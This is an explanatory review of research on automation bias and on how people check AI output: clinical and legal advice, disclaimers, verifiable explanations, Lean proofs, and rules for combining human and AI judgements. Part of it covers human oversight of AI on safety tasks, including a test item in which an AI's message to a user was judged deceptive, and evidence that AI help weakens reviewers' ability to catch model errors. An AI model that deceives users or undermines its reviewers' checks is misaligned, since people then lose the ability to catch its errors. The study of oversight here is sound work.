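In their first trial, Qazi and colleagues found that planted errors in ChatGPT's advice lowered physicians' diagnostic scores. Their second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (June 2026), tested a remedy that includes a form of triangulation. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

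Half of the design was a plain statistic: the treatment group saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests. The other half was a rating of the particular recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. According to the trial's registered plan, three models each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the colour:

- **Red:** the average was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard tests.
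- **Orange:** the average was above that accuracy but below 100%.
- **Green:** all three models were 100% confident.

The control group saw only the recommendations. Graders who did not know which group each physician was in scored the treatment group 7.6 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the cues made no difference on the three cases with sound advice, the gain on the cases with flawed advice was about 15 points.

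This is good evidence that the package helped, but it does not isolate the effect of consulting other models. Every physician who saw the traffic light also saw the accuracy figure, which alone may have made them more careful. The three raters were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, the model that had given the advice. To measure what the other two added, the researchers would have needed a group whose traffic light depended on GPT-5.1 alone.

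The planted errors were probably also easier for the raters to catch than ordinary ones. Researchers had inserted them, so they were not GPT-5.1's own mistakes, and there was no particular reason for the other models to share them. In ordinary use, at least one of the three raters is prone to the same errors as the adviser. The correlation would then be higher, and more bad advice would get a reassuring colour.

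Averaging can also hide disagreement between models. Suppose ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard tests were 80%. Ratings of 100%, 100% and 50% would average 83% and produce an orange light, just as three ratings of 99% would. A physician might want to know that one model's rating was much lower, and why.

### Disclaimers, highlights and hidden answers

Cues do not always help people tell good advice from bad. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) recruited 400 people to answer two logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test and make two estimates of the number of beans in a jar. Participants answered each question, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that about half of it was good and half bad.

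One group saw the advice as it was, and the other three saw a modified version:

- **Disclaimer:** a sentence reminded people to verify the information.
- **Uncertainty highlighting:** words that the model had been less certain to choose appeared in pink or red.
- **Implicit answer:** the advice gave the reasoning but left people to work out the answer it supported.

The results for the reasoning questions, counting only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer, were:

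| Version of the advice | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Ratio of following right advice to following wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
| Uncertainty highlighting | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 63% | 1.54 |

Bo and colleagues tested three designs (a disclaimer, highlighting and implicit answers) using a ratio that compares how often people followed right and wrong advice. A ratio of 1 would mean that they followed both equally often. On the reasoning questions, only the disclaimer raised the ratio significantly (p = 0.04). On the jar questions, none of the designs did under any of three definitions of reliance. One p-value just under 0.05 among 12 comparisons is weak evidence that disclaimers work. Highlighting and implicit answers made people reject more wrong advice, but they also seemed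 to make people reject more right advice, although that second change was not statistically significant. None of the designs significantly changed accuracy on either task.

The highlighting may have failed partly because it marked improbable words rather than false claims. A language model produces text in pieces, usually words or parts of words, and gives each possible next piece a probability. Bo and colleagues used pink for pieces with a probability below about 61% and red for those below about 37%. A word can have a low probability because several synonyms would have fitted equally well, and every word in a false sentence can have a high probability. Participants learned that the colours meant uncertainty, but not what kind of uncertainty they showed.

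Implicit answers took the most effort to use. On the jar questions, people had to finish the calculation themselves to find out what the AI recommended, and many seem not to have bothered. When Bo and colleagues counted any move towards the AI's figure as reliance, people followed helpful advice in 67% of cases with the implicit answer, compared with 91% with the unmodified advice. People also took much longer with the implicit answer.

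On the reasoning questions, people's confidence rose more when they chose wrongly whether to follow the advice than when they chose correctly. Among people who followed the advice, only those given the disclaimer version gained less confidence when the advice was wrong than when it was right.

Participants in the experiment could not ask follow-up questions, and the researchers had told them not to consult outside sources. The disclaimer urged them to verify the advice, but they could only think it over again. The results show how people respond to signs of doubt, but they are less informative about triangulation, because participants might have used the same signs better if they could have consulted a source.

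### Making answers cheaper to check

AI systems often explain their answers, and people hope that a flawed explanation will reveal a wrong answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the answer. An explanation may accurately describe how the AI reached its answer without helping people check whether that answer is correct.

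The main example is a maze, where the AI is asked whether any path leads to the exit. If the AI only answers "yes", the person has to trust it or solve the maze. If it draws the path, the person can trace it to check that it doesn't cross a wall. Many problems in mathematics and computing also have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check.

Most AI answers don't come with an explanation that is enough to check them. For example, an AI that classes a film review as positive might highlight the praise for the special effects as its reason. The praise is real, but the review may go on to call the film terrible, so the reader has to read all of it anyway. By contrast, a highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopedia is enough to confirm where Einstein was born, even though the two explanations look the same on screen.

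A check may also answer only part of a question. If an AI's path through a maze crosses a wall, its reasoning failed, but another path may exist. If the question is which of three exits is closest, a correct path to one exit is not enough, and Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest path to each. Similarly, a link to the right page of a judgment can confirm that the court said what a legal brief claims, but it cannot rule out that a later court said the opposite.

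When people can verify answers, even a poor AI is useful. Suppose a person always recognises whether the AI is right and solves the problem alone when it is not. If the AI's accuracy is *a* and the person is right on a share *h* of the problems that the AI gets wrong, then

joint accuracy = *a* + (1 − *a*)*h*.

In Fok and Weld's example, an AI that is right only 10% of the time would raise a person's accuracy from 80% to 82%.

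To support their theory, Fok and Weld sorted 29 published comparisons by whether the explanation allowed verification. In all five where it did, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did just as well with the AI's answer and confidence score as with an explanation. The theory is plausible, but this close match is not an independent test of it, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification and already knew the results. In two cases with similar tasks, multiple-choice questions about long texts, they classed one set of written arguments as unverifiable and another, which people could question interactively, as verifiable.

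Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the effort of doing the task alone and the risk of accepting the answer unchecked. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance most when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check. They tested this with mazes that had four possible exits. The AI was right 80% of the time, and when it was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall.

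The first experiment had 340 participants and three sizes of maze. In mazes of 10 by 10 squares, people accepted wrong answers about equally often with and without the highlighted path, as the researchers had predicted. The researchers expected the path to help in mazes of 25 by 25 and 50 by 50, but it clearly did so only in the largest. Further experiments varied the effort of checking, for instance by replacing the path with written directions ("left, up, right, up"). Easier explanations reduced overreliance more, as did paying people more for correct answers.

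Errors in the maze were easy to check because anyone who followed the line could see them. Professional work rarely allows such a clean check, but people can sometimes test an explanation piece by piece. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared different kinds of explanation for suggested diagnoses and found that setting out the reasoning helped physicians spot and correct the model's errors. A physician can compare each stated reason with the patient's images and symptoms.

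### Cheaper checks and added authority

The same feature of an answer may make it easier to check or only make it more convincing. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) draws this distinction in a review of research relevant to systems that answer on an organisation's behalf, such as an airline's chatbot or an employer's help tool. People use these systems to get something done rather than to judge their accuracy, and they may assume from the organisation's name that somebody has already checked the answers.

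Blanchard and colleagues separate scepticism (realising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). Each can occur without the others. For example, a person may doubt an answer but use it anyway, or reject it without checking it. Nearly all the studies they reviewed measured reliance, but few directly measured scepticism or verification.

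In an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025), which the review summarises, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the response cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make an answer easier to check, while an explanation can make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

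A citation probably gives evidence to readers who open it and makes the work look careful to those who don't. Judges could easily discover the invented citations in legal briefs by looking them up, but hurried lawyers had taken the citations as a reason not to check. Quoting the relevant passage beside the claim is more useful than a link because the reader can compare the two without leaving the page, but this works only if the quotation comes directly from the source and not from the model.

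In their review, Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings performed poorly. In a randomised trial with medical students, a notice saying "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how they used its diagnostic advice. In another experiment, discrediting AI as a source made people trust it less in general but did not make them less susceptible to particular false claims. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising, since they tell people what to check. The review also cites an experiment by Bo and colleagues as evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. That is hard to reconcile with the experiment's results, because the disclaimer was the only design that significantly improved how people used the advice.

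Having correct information nearby is not enough. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's misleading advice, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the same website.

### How people check legal advice

Outside experiments, people decide for themselves whether to check AI output. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) analysed 153 first-person accounts on Reddit of using AI for a real legal problem, along with 5,341 reactions from other users. A minority described comparing answers from several models. Some posted the advice and asked other users to evaluate it before they acted, which Owens and colleagues call "distributed counsel". Most accounts did not mention any check.

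Owens and colleagues conclude that people usually act on a chatbot's legal advice because it sounds like a lawyer and reassures them. Their evidence supports a weaker claim, because people may check the advice without mentioning it in their posts. Reddit users who write about their legal problems may also differ from people who keep them private. Still, the accounts show that some people without a lawyer seek a second opinion, sometimes from another chatbot.

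Asking a second model may be a poor way to check an answer to a legal question. Owens and colleagues cite research finding that models do better on prominent, frequently cited courts than on obscure ones because of what their training data contain, so two models are likely to be weak on the same questions about local rules. An experienced person on a forum may know the local court and so make different mistakes, but a stranger may also be repeating what a chatbot told them. The court's own website, or a call to its clerk, is a better check on a filing deadline than a second model or a forum.

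### Tests, known answers and proofs

A test can check, without relying on anyone's opinion, whether a program returns the right total for a given input. But it covers only the cases somebody thought of, as the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment found. If the agent that wrote the code also writes the tests, it can build the same misunderstanding into both, so the expected results should come from the requirements or from a person who has not read the code.

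Before trusting an AI system to check new work, people can give it a known-answer test, which uses work whose faults are already known. Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, compares this to calibrating a laboratory balance and demonstrates it with an organic chemistry report that an instructor wrote for the purpose. One version was correct, and five others each contained a planted fault. The correct version is needed because a checker that objected to everything would catch every fault and still be useless.

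Each version was given to the free public version of ChatGPT in a separate conversation, with three successive requests: a neutral request to evaluate the result, a second prompted by a teaching assistant's unspecified concern that something was wrong, and a request for a line-by-line audit. ChatGPT caught three of the five faults at the first request and the other two at the second. It also raised speculative concerns about the correct report, but kept the right calculation.

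Finding a fault did not guarantee that ChatGPT would correct it properly. In one version, the scale of the experiment was wrong. ChatGPT recognised the units problem at the second request but kept a conclusion about the chemicals that was true only at the wrong scale. A reviewer who saw that the AI had found the error might reasonably have assumed its new answer was right.

This pilot demonstrates the method, but with only one report and six conversations, it provides little evidence about ChatGPT. The requests always came in the same order, so it also can't show whether the teaching assistant's doubts helped or a plain second look would have worked as well. Reliable estimates need many more cases. If a checker catches all five planted errors, its true detection rate could still be as low as 55% at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that it catches at least 95% of such errors, it would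 have to catch about 60 out of 60, and even then the result would apply only to errors like the planted ones.

Proof checkers give much stronger guarantees, but only for work that people can state mathematically. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author writes a theorem and its proof in a form that a computer can read. A small core program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the rules. The check is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, and however confident either was. A proof can be very hard to find and still be mechanical to check. A fault in the AI's reasoning also doesn't make the kernel more likely to make the same mistake.

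Mathematicians already use Lean as a checkpoint. The theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity (September 2026) described two projects on the equations that govern fluid flow. OpenAI had written its results fully in Lean. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced three results with Lean-checked proofs and held back a fourth because its check had not finished.

A proof about software covers only the mathematical description of the program. Amazon's cloud business used Lean to prove security properties of Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. The proofs concern a model of Cedar, so Amazon's engineers also run the model and the production code on the same inputs and compare the results. This is ordinary testing, so it can miss differences that those inputs don't reveal.

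In November 2026, a proof in Lean settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). It is 17 million lines long, too many for a person to review one by one. Lean's community certified it as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

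People still have to check that the theorem in the file is the one mathematicians care about. The Riemann hypothesis is that every point where the zeta function equals zero, apart from a known set of "trivial" ones, lies on a particular line. A formal version with one extra condition might be much easier to prove, and Lean would still accept the proof. Reviewers therefore have to read the statement and the definitions it uses, and confirm that the proof adds no assumptions.

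*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, more than a year before the proof. Reviewers can compare the new theorem with that statement, which was written by people who had no proof to defend. To do so, they read a few lines and the definitions behind them instead of 17 million lines.

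## AI help for reviewers, and rules for combining human and AI judgements

Most work has no equivalent of a proof checker, so an organisation has to rely on the judgement of a person, an AI system, or both. It can combine their judgements in two ways. With assistance, the AI gives the person material such as candidate answers or search results before they judge, and the person's answer is final. With a choosing rule, the person and the AI answer separately, and the rule picks one answer in each case, for example the one given with more confidence.

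### What a perfect chooser could gain

Combining judgements can help only where one side is right and the other wrong. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, name the two kinds of case:

opportunity Ω = Pr(person right, AI wrong),

risk *R* = Pr(person wrong, AI right).

A perfect chooser picks a right answer whenever either side has one, so

accuracy of a perfect chooser = Pr(AI right) + Ω,

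and its gain over the better of the two is the smaller of Ω and *R*. In the earlier worked example, where the AI scored 80% and the reviewer alone 78%, the opportunity was 10% and the risk 12%, so a perfect chooser would score 90%.

In practice, rules for combining human and AI answers sometimes choose the wrong one. One kind of rule uses the AI's answer by default and switches to the person's in some cases. A switch affects the number of correct answers only when exactly one of the two is right, adding one if the person is right and removing one if the AI is. Such a rule therefore improves on the AI alone only if the person is right in more than half of those switches.

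The opportunity also depends on how far the two sets of errors overlap:

overlap *C* = Pr(both wrong) − Pr(person wrong) × Pr(AI wrong),

Ω = Pr(person right) × Pr(AI wrong) − *C*.

If the errors in the worked example were independent, the opportunity would be 0.78 × 0.20, or 15.6%. But both sides were wrong on 10% of the questions, 5.6 points more than the 4.4% expected by chance, which reduces the opportunity to 10%.

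### The average result

A widely cited 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues covered 106 experiments on human–AI combinations. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average, they did not achieve complementarity, which would have required outperforming both.

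*Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises differences that the averages obscure. Human-AI combinations lost accuracy on decisions but improved on creating content. They outperformed both people alone and the AI alone when people were better than the AI to begin with, and typically did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Considered separately, the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear overall effect.

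Most of those experiments used older, non-generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by members of the same team, updates the analysis and finds similar results. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most did not test the AI alone. Results varied so much between experiments that neither average predicts the result for a particular task well.

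### Helping people on safety tasks

Shi and colleagues, led by Rishub Jain of Sampura Research, looked for complementarity in tasks similar to overseeing AI systems. They recruited 416 people through Prolific, an online research platform, and collected 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items. For some items, people judged whether an AI's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. Other items tested facts, reasoning, cultural knowledge and fairness.

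Three people judged each item without help, and the group's answer was the most common one among them. These groups were right on 62.5% of items, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Group right | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) |
| Group wrong | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% |

A perfect chooser would therefore score 78.0%, or 76.6% with Google's Gemini 3 Flash in place of Sonnet. These gains are probably larger than they would be in ordinary work, because the researchers kept only tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%.

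People were useful partners because their errors were less correlated with the models' errors (0.41) than the two models' errors were with each other (0.60). On household tasks with clearly specified objects and actions, the groups refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that the groups accepted. Sonnet made fewer needless refusals. It accepted 15 safe instructions that the groups refused, while the groups accepted only one that Sonnet refused.

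Shi and colleagues then tested two kinds of help. The simpler one offered candidate answers:

1. Sonnet produced its three most likely answers, each with a short reason.
2. The interface showed them in random order, without the model's confidence.
3. The rater gave a final answer.

The other kind split the task into parts:

1. Gemini stated the overall aim and divided the task into subtasks.
2. It answered each subtask several times, and the share of matching answers served as its confidence.
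3. The interface filled in the confident answers, which the rater could edit, and left the others for the rater.
4. Gemini split unresolved subtasks further or combined the answers into a final response for the rater to review.

| | Candidate answers (Sonnet) | Subtasks (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| Group accuracy, all items | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Group accuracy where the model was wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
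| Group accuracy where the model was right | up 7.3 points | up 11.5 points |
| Opportunity | 12.7% → about 7% | 13.2% → about 8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed because gains where the model was right offset losses where it was wrong. But the groups with help corrected far fewer of the model's errors. If someone always chose correctly between these groups' answers and the model's, they would score about 72% with Sonnet and 71% with Gemini, five or six points lower than with unaided groups.

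Offering alternatives did not prevent this. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on the deception questions. In one of these questions, an AI had told a user they were statistically less likely to have an eating disorder, which assumed the user was male. It then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three unaided raters called this deceptive, which matched the answer key. Sonnet listed that reading as an alternative, but two of the three raters who saw its candidates said the message was not deceptive.

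The subtasks left people with little to do. On the culture questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions. The subtasks it chose could also steer raters. When people compared two replies to a worried writer, Gemini wrote a subtask about which reply gave more "empathetic and detailed validation" and filled in the answer. All three aided raters then preferred the reply Gemini had picked, although all three unaided raters had chosen the other, which the answer key marked as correct.

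Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational. They ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of random assignment, so the groups may have differed in skill or effort. For the household tasks, only 11 people made the unaided judgements, while 43 made those with subtasks. Still, a less skilled group would probably do worse on all kinds of item. The aided groups did worse where the model was wrong and better where it was right, as would be expected if people followed the model.

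The effect of help also varied widely between tasks. Both kinds of help raised accuracy on the fairness questions by more than 30 points, but the candidate answers lowered accuracy on a set of factual questions by 26 points. The AI helpers could not search the web for those factual questions, although Shi and colleagues' comparison models could.

### Why choosing rules added little

Choosing rules keep the person's judgement independent, so they should preserve the opportunity. Shi and colleagues tried three:

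- **Compare:** take whichever answer has the higher confidence.
- **Threshold:** take the person's answer when the model's confidence is below a set level.
- **Predict:** use both confidences to estimate how likely each side is to be right, then take the likelier answer.

They set the rules on some items and tested them on the other 3,163, using 260 combinations of task, confidence measure, adjustment and pairing of people with a model. Even with the best rule for each combination, picked after the results were known, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the people or the model, whichever was more accurate. Across all test items, the best rule for combining Sonnet with unaided groups scored 68.0%, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone and 79.1% for a perfect chooser between the two.

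The main obstacle was that the confidence scores had limited sensitivity. The area under the curve was 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence, 0.68 for Gemini's and 0.64 for agreement within the human groups, where 0.5 is chance. Shi and colleagues adjusted the scores to match past accuracy more closely, but better calibration did not necessarily improve sensitivity.

Confident errors were especially hard to catch. On 39 unsafe household tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times, so the compare rule kept it even though the human group was right. With Gemini, the predict rule chose the model's answer on every item, so it missed all 418 available corrections. With Sonnet, the predict rule used the human answer on 83 more items than the compare rule did, which fixed 17 errors and introduced 16.

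A large gap in ability makes it even harder to choose between human and AI answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues), from an earlier project that Jain also led, compared people with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The model scored 68.9% and the human groups 49.9%. Only the humans were right in 8.9% of cases (the opportunity), which implies that only the AI was right in about 28% (the risk). The AI was therefore right in about three-quarters of the cases where only one side was. The best rule for combining their judgements added 0.4 points, too little for the study to distinguish from no gain.

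### Fact-checking, where choosing worked

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports better results on a single task. People or an AI fact-checker rated 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini as accurate or inaccurate. The fact-checker searched the web, rated each sentence 50 times and took the most common rating. Its confidence was the share of the 50 ratings that matched the most common one.

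In a study by Jain and colleagues, the AI was right on 87.7% of sentences and groups of people on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right on 71.3% and the AI on 60.5%. Using people's ratings for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%. The rule worked because the AI's accuracy fell much more than people's on the low-confidence sentences. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold from among those that performed best on the same sentences, so the gain may be slightly smaller on new ones.

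They also gave separate groups of people different parts of the fact-checker's output. The best version showed search results and quoted evidence, without the AI's reasoning or verdict. On the 280 uncertain sentences, it had these effects on individual raters:

| What raters saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
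| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | significantly below 61.5% |

The full output helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. Evidence alone improved accuracy when the AI was right without lowering it when the AI was wrong. This fits Fok and Weld's argument about verification, because a reader can judge a quoted passage without adopting the AI's conclusion.

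The choosing rule reached 91.3% accuracy when raters were given evidence, compared with 89.3% without it. But the raters with evidence came from a later round, and some had already practised the task. In a further round, unaided raters had improved enough for the rule to reach 90.3%, even with fewer votes per sentence. Practice may therefore account for part of the two-point gain.

By that round, showing raters evidence no longer improved their accuracy on the uncertain sentences, and showing them the full output, with the AI's verdict and confidence, significantly reduced it. Help that makes new reviewers more accurate can therefore make experienced ones less accurate.

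### Deciding which cases to automate

Jain and colleagues compared the AI with people who had not seen its answer, then chose a threshold. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, use a different comparison, because showing people a prediction changes both what they believe and how hard they work. They measure *V*(*x*), the accuracy of people who see an AI's estimate *x* of the probability that a statement is true. Simply following a well-calibrated AI would be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. Their rule is therefore:

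- give the case to a person if *V*(*x*) is at least as large as the larger of *x* and 1 − *x*;
- otherwise, let the AI decide.

The estimate of *V* comes from an experiment in which 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. They saw estimates from GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024, and could search the web. When the AI's estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so their judgement added information. When the estimate was below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than if they had followed the AI.

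A second experiment, with 2,000 people, compared five policies. The first row of the table is the AI's own accuracy.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| People alone | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| People, with one of three coarse estimates | 72.5% |
| AI when confident, people alone on the rest | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, people with its estimate on the rest | 74.9% |

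Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about gave the best results. Showing people its estimates on the remaining cases then added only 0.2 points (not statistically significant), because an estimate near 50% contains little information. A statistical model combining people's ratings with the AI's estimates would have scored 75.3%, so even a much more sophisticated rule for choosing between them could have gained little more.

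People underweighted the AI's estimates, which seems to be more because they overrated their own information than because they distrusted the AI. When they said they were certain that a statement was false, it was true 29% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting distrust of the AI would add only 0.1. These estimates depend on assumptions about how people combine information. By contrast, an earlier study by Agarwal and others found that professional radiologists underweighted AI predictions without being overconfident in their own readings.

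People also put in less effort when the AI's estimate was more certain, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the estimate was 100% than when it was 50%. Agarwal and colleagues found that this drop in effort made people's own information only slightly less accurate, so underweighting the AI did more harm than the reduced effort.

These findings are consistent with the experiments on automation bias, because the same people can rely on AI too much in some cases and too little in others. Here, the AI's confident estimates were usually right, so rejecting them was the worse mistake.

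In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimate the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model with web search. The model alone would be right on 86.4% of statements. The best policy would still give people 13.9% of the cases, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but would raise accuracy by only 0.4 points. If people decided every case with the model's estimate in view, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These predictions assume that people would respond to the new model's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's.

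### When help is worth having

AI help has generally improved decisions that a person has to make. It raised accuracy by 3.4 points in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, and both meta-analyses found that people did better with it than without it. The case for help is weaker when the AI could decide alone and would be more accurate than people using it.

The form of help also matters. Showing evidence without a verdict is the most promising option for reviewers who can judge the evidence, although the support comes from one fact-checking task. Splitting up a task can help if the parts preserve the original question. In Xu and colleagues' study, subtasks improved people's accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts, but people given subtasks got none of the deception questions right. The model had divided conversations by subject, such as gardening, and none of the subtasks covered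 whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. Both results come from a small set of cases on which the model was least confident.

Average accuracy can also be the wrong goal. In Shi and colleagues' study, reviewers judged unsafe plans for the household robot correctly 89.7% of the time without help, 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks, while accuracy on safe plans rose with help. If carrying out an unsafe plan does far more harm than refusing a safe one, unaided reviewers are the better safeguard even where help raises overall accuracy.

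An organisation can find out which situation it is in by having people judge a random sample of cases without AI help, then comparing their answers and the AI's with the outcomes. This sample gives the opportunity and the risk, and a second sample judged with help shows whether reviewers still correct the AI's errors. The organisation would need to repeat the test whenever it changes the model and as its reviewers gain experience, because the raters in Jain and colleagues' study no longer needed their help once they had practised.

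## Keeping reviewers attentive and skilled

Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers got better with practice, but other changes over months can make reviewers less effective. As an AI system improves, its errors become rarer, and people tend to miss rare things. A long run of correct output also gives reviewers less reason to look closely, and people who review work instead of doing it may lose the skill they need to judge it. The evidence that people miss rare errors is strong, but the evidence that scrutiny and skill decline is weaker.

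### Rare errors

Psychologists study rare errors with visual search tasks, in which people look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, and report whether it is there. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the trials contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

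*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to distinguish targets from other items did not reliably change. Radiologists and airport screeners did not differ reliably from novices. The true shift may be smaller, because smaller studies reported larger shifts and more than half of the eligible results lacked usable data.

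Requiring more evidence is partly rational. Suppose a reviewer gets an impression of how suspicious each item looks. Impressions of sound and faulty items follow two bell curves of equal width, with averages *d* = 3 standard deviations apart. The reviewer flags every item above some threshold. If a share *p* of items is faulty, the threshold that produces the fewest mistakes, measured in standard deviations above the midpoint between the two averages, is

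threshold = ln((1 − *p*) / *p*) / *d*.

| Share of items that are faulty | Best threshold | Faulty items missed | Sound items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 7% | 7% |
| 10% | 0.73 | 22% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 1.53 | 51% | 0.1% |

When 1% of items are faulty, a reviewer who minimizes total mistakes will miss half of the faulty ones. That policy is best only if missing an error does as much harm as raising a false alarm. If a miss did 99 times as much harm, the best threshold for flagging an item would return to zero, the neutral point.

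People may also search less. In the experiments in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people looked at fewer objects as targets became rarer. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) proposes that people's attention drifts when targets are rare. Simple ways of making people search harder have mostly failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including a compulsory delay before answering and live feedback on which parts of the display a person had not yet looked at.

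Checking a legal brief differs from searching a picture, so the size of the effect may not carry over. If it does, many experiments on AI advice overstate how vigilant reviewers would be at work, because the AI in those experiments was wrong in at least a fifth of cases.

### Accurate AI and effort

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, models a reviewer who can always find the right answer by making an effort. The reviewer does so only if it would raise the chance of a right answer by more than *C*, which reflects how burdensome the effort is. This means checking only answers whose chance of being right is below 1 − *C*. If *C* is ten percentage points, that threshold is 90%. With a more accurate AI, more answers exceed the threshold, so the reviewer checks fewer of them, and the reviewer and AI together can make more mistakes than if the AI were less accurate.

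To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each on the applicant's mathematical ability, which an international skills survey had measured. Some recruiters had no AI. The others received recommendations and knew how accurate these were: about 75%, about 85% or almost perfect. The first 12 applications were practice with feedback. The results for the other 32, adjusted for the recruiters' characteristics, were:

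| Accuracy of the AI | Recommendations followed | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | n/a | 72% | 20 |
| 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Almost perfect | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters spent about 60% longer on each application with the 75% AI than with the 85% AI. They were also one point more accurate with the 75% AI, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The difference approached significance only on a scale that also counted recruiters' confidence in each decision (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments).

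Recruiters with high-quality AI made slightly better decisions than those with none, though the difference was not significant. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a popular book's incorrect claim that they made worse ones.

Lack of effort was also only part of the problem. Recruiters with the 85% AI would have gained about 11 points by accepting every recommendation, so they must have overturned more right recommendations than wrong ones. In the model, effort always leads to the right answer, but recruiters working alone were right only 72% of the time.

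The experiment took about an hour, so it shows how people respond when they know an AI is accurate, but not how months of success would affect them. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the programmers seemed to lose their renewed care after a single success, but the evidence was only suggestive.

### Loss of skill

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI systems can mark possible polyps on the screen during the examination. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied examinations that Polish doctors performed without AI, before and after their centres introduced such a system. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to about 22%, according to *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* (2025).

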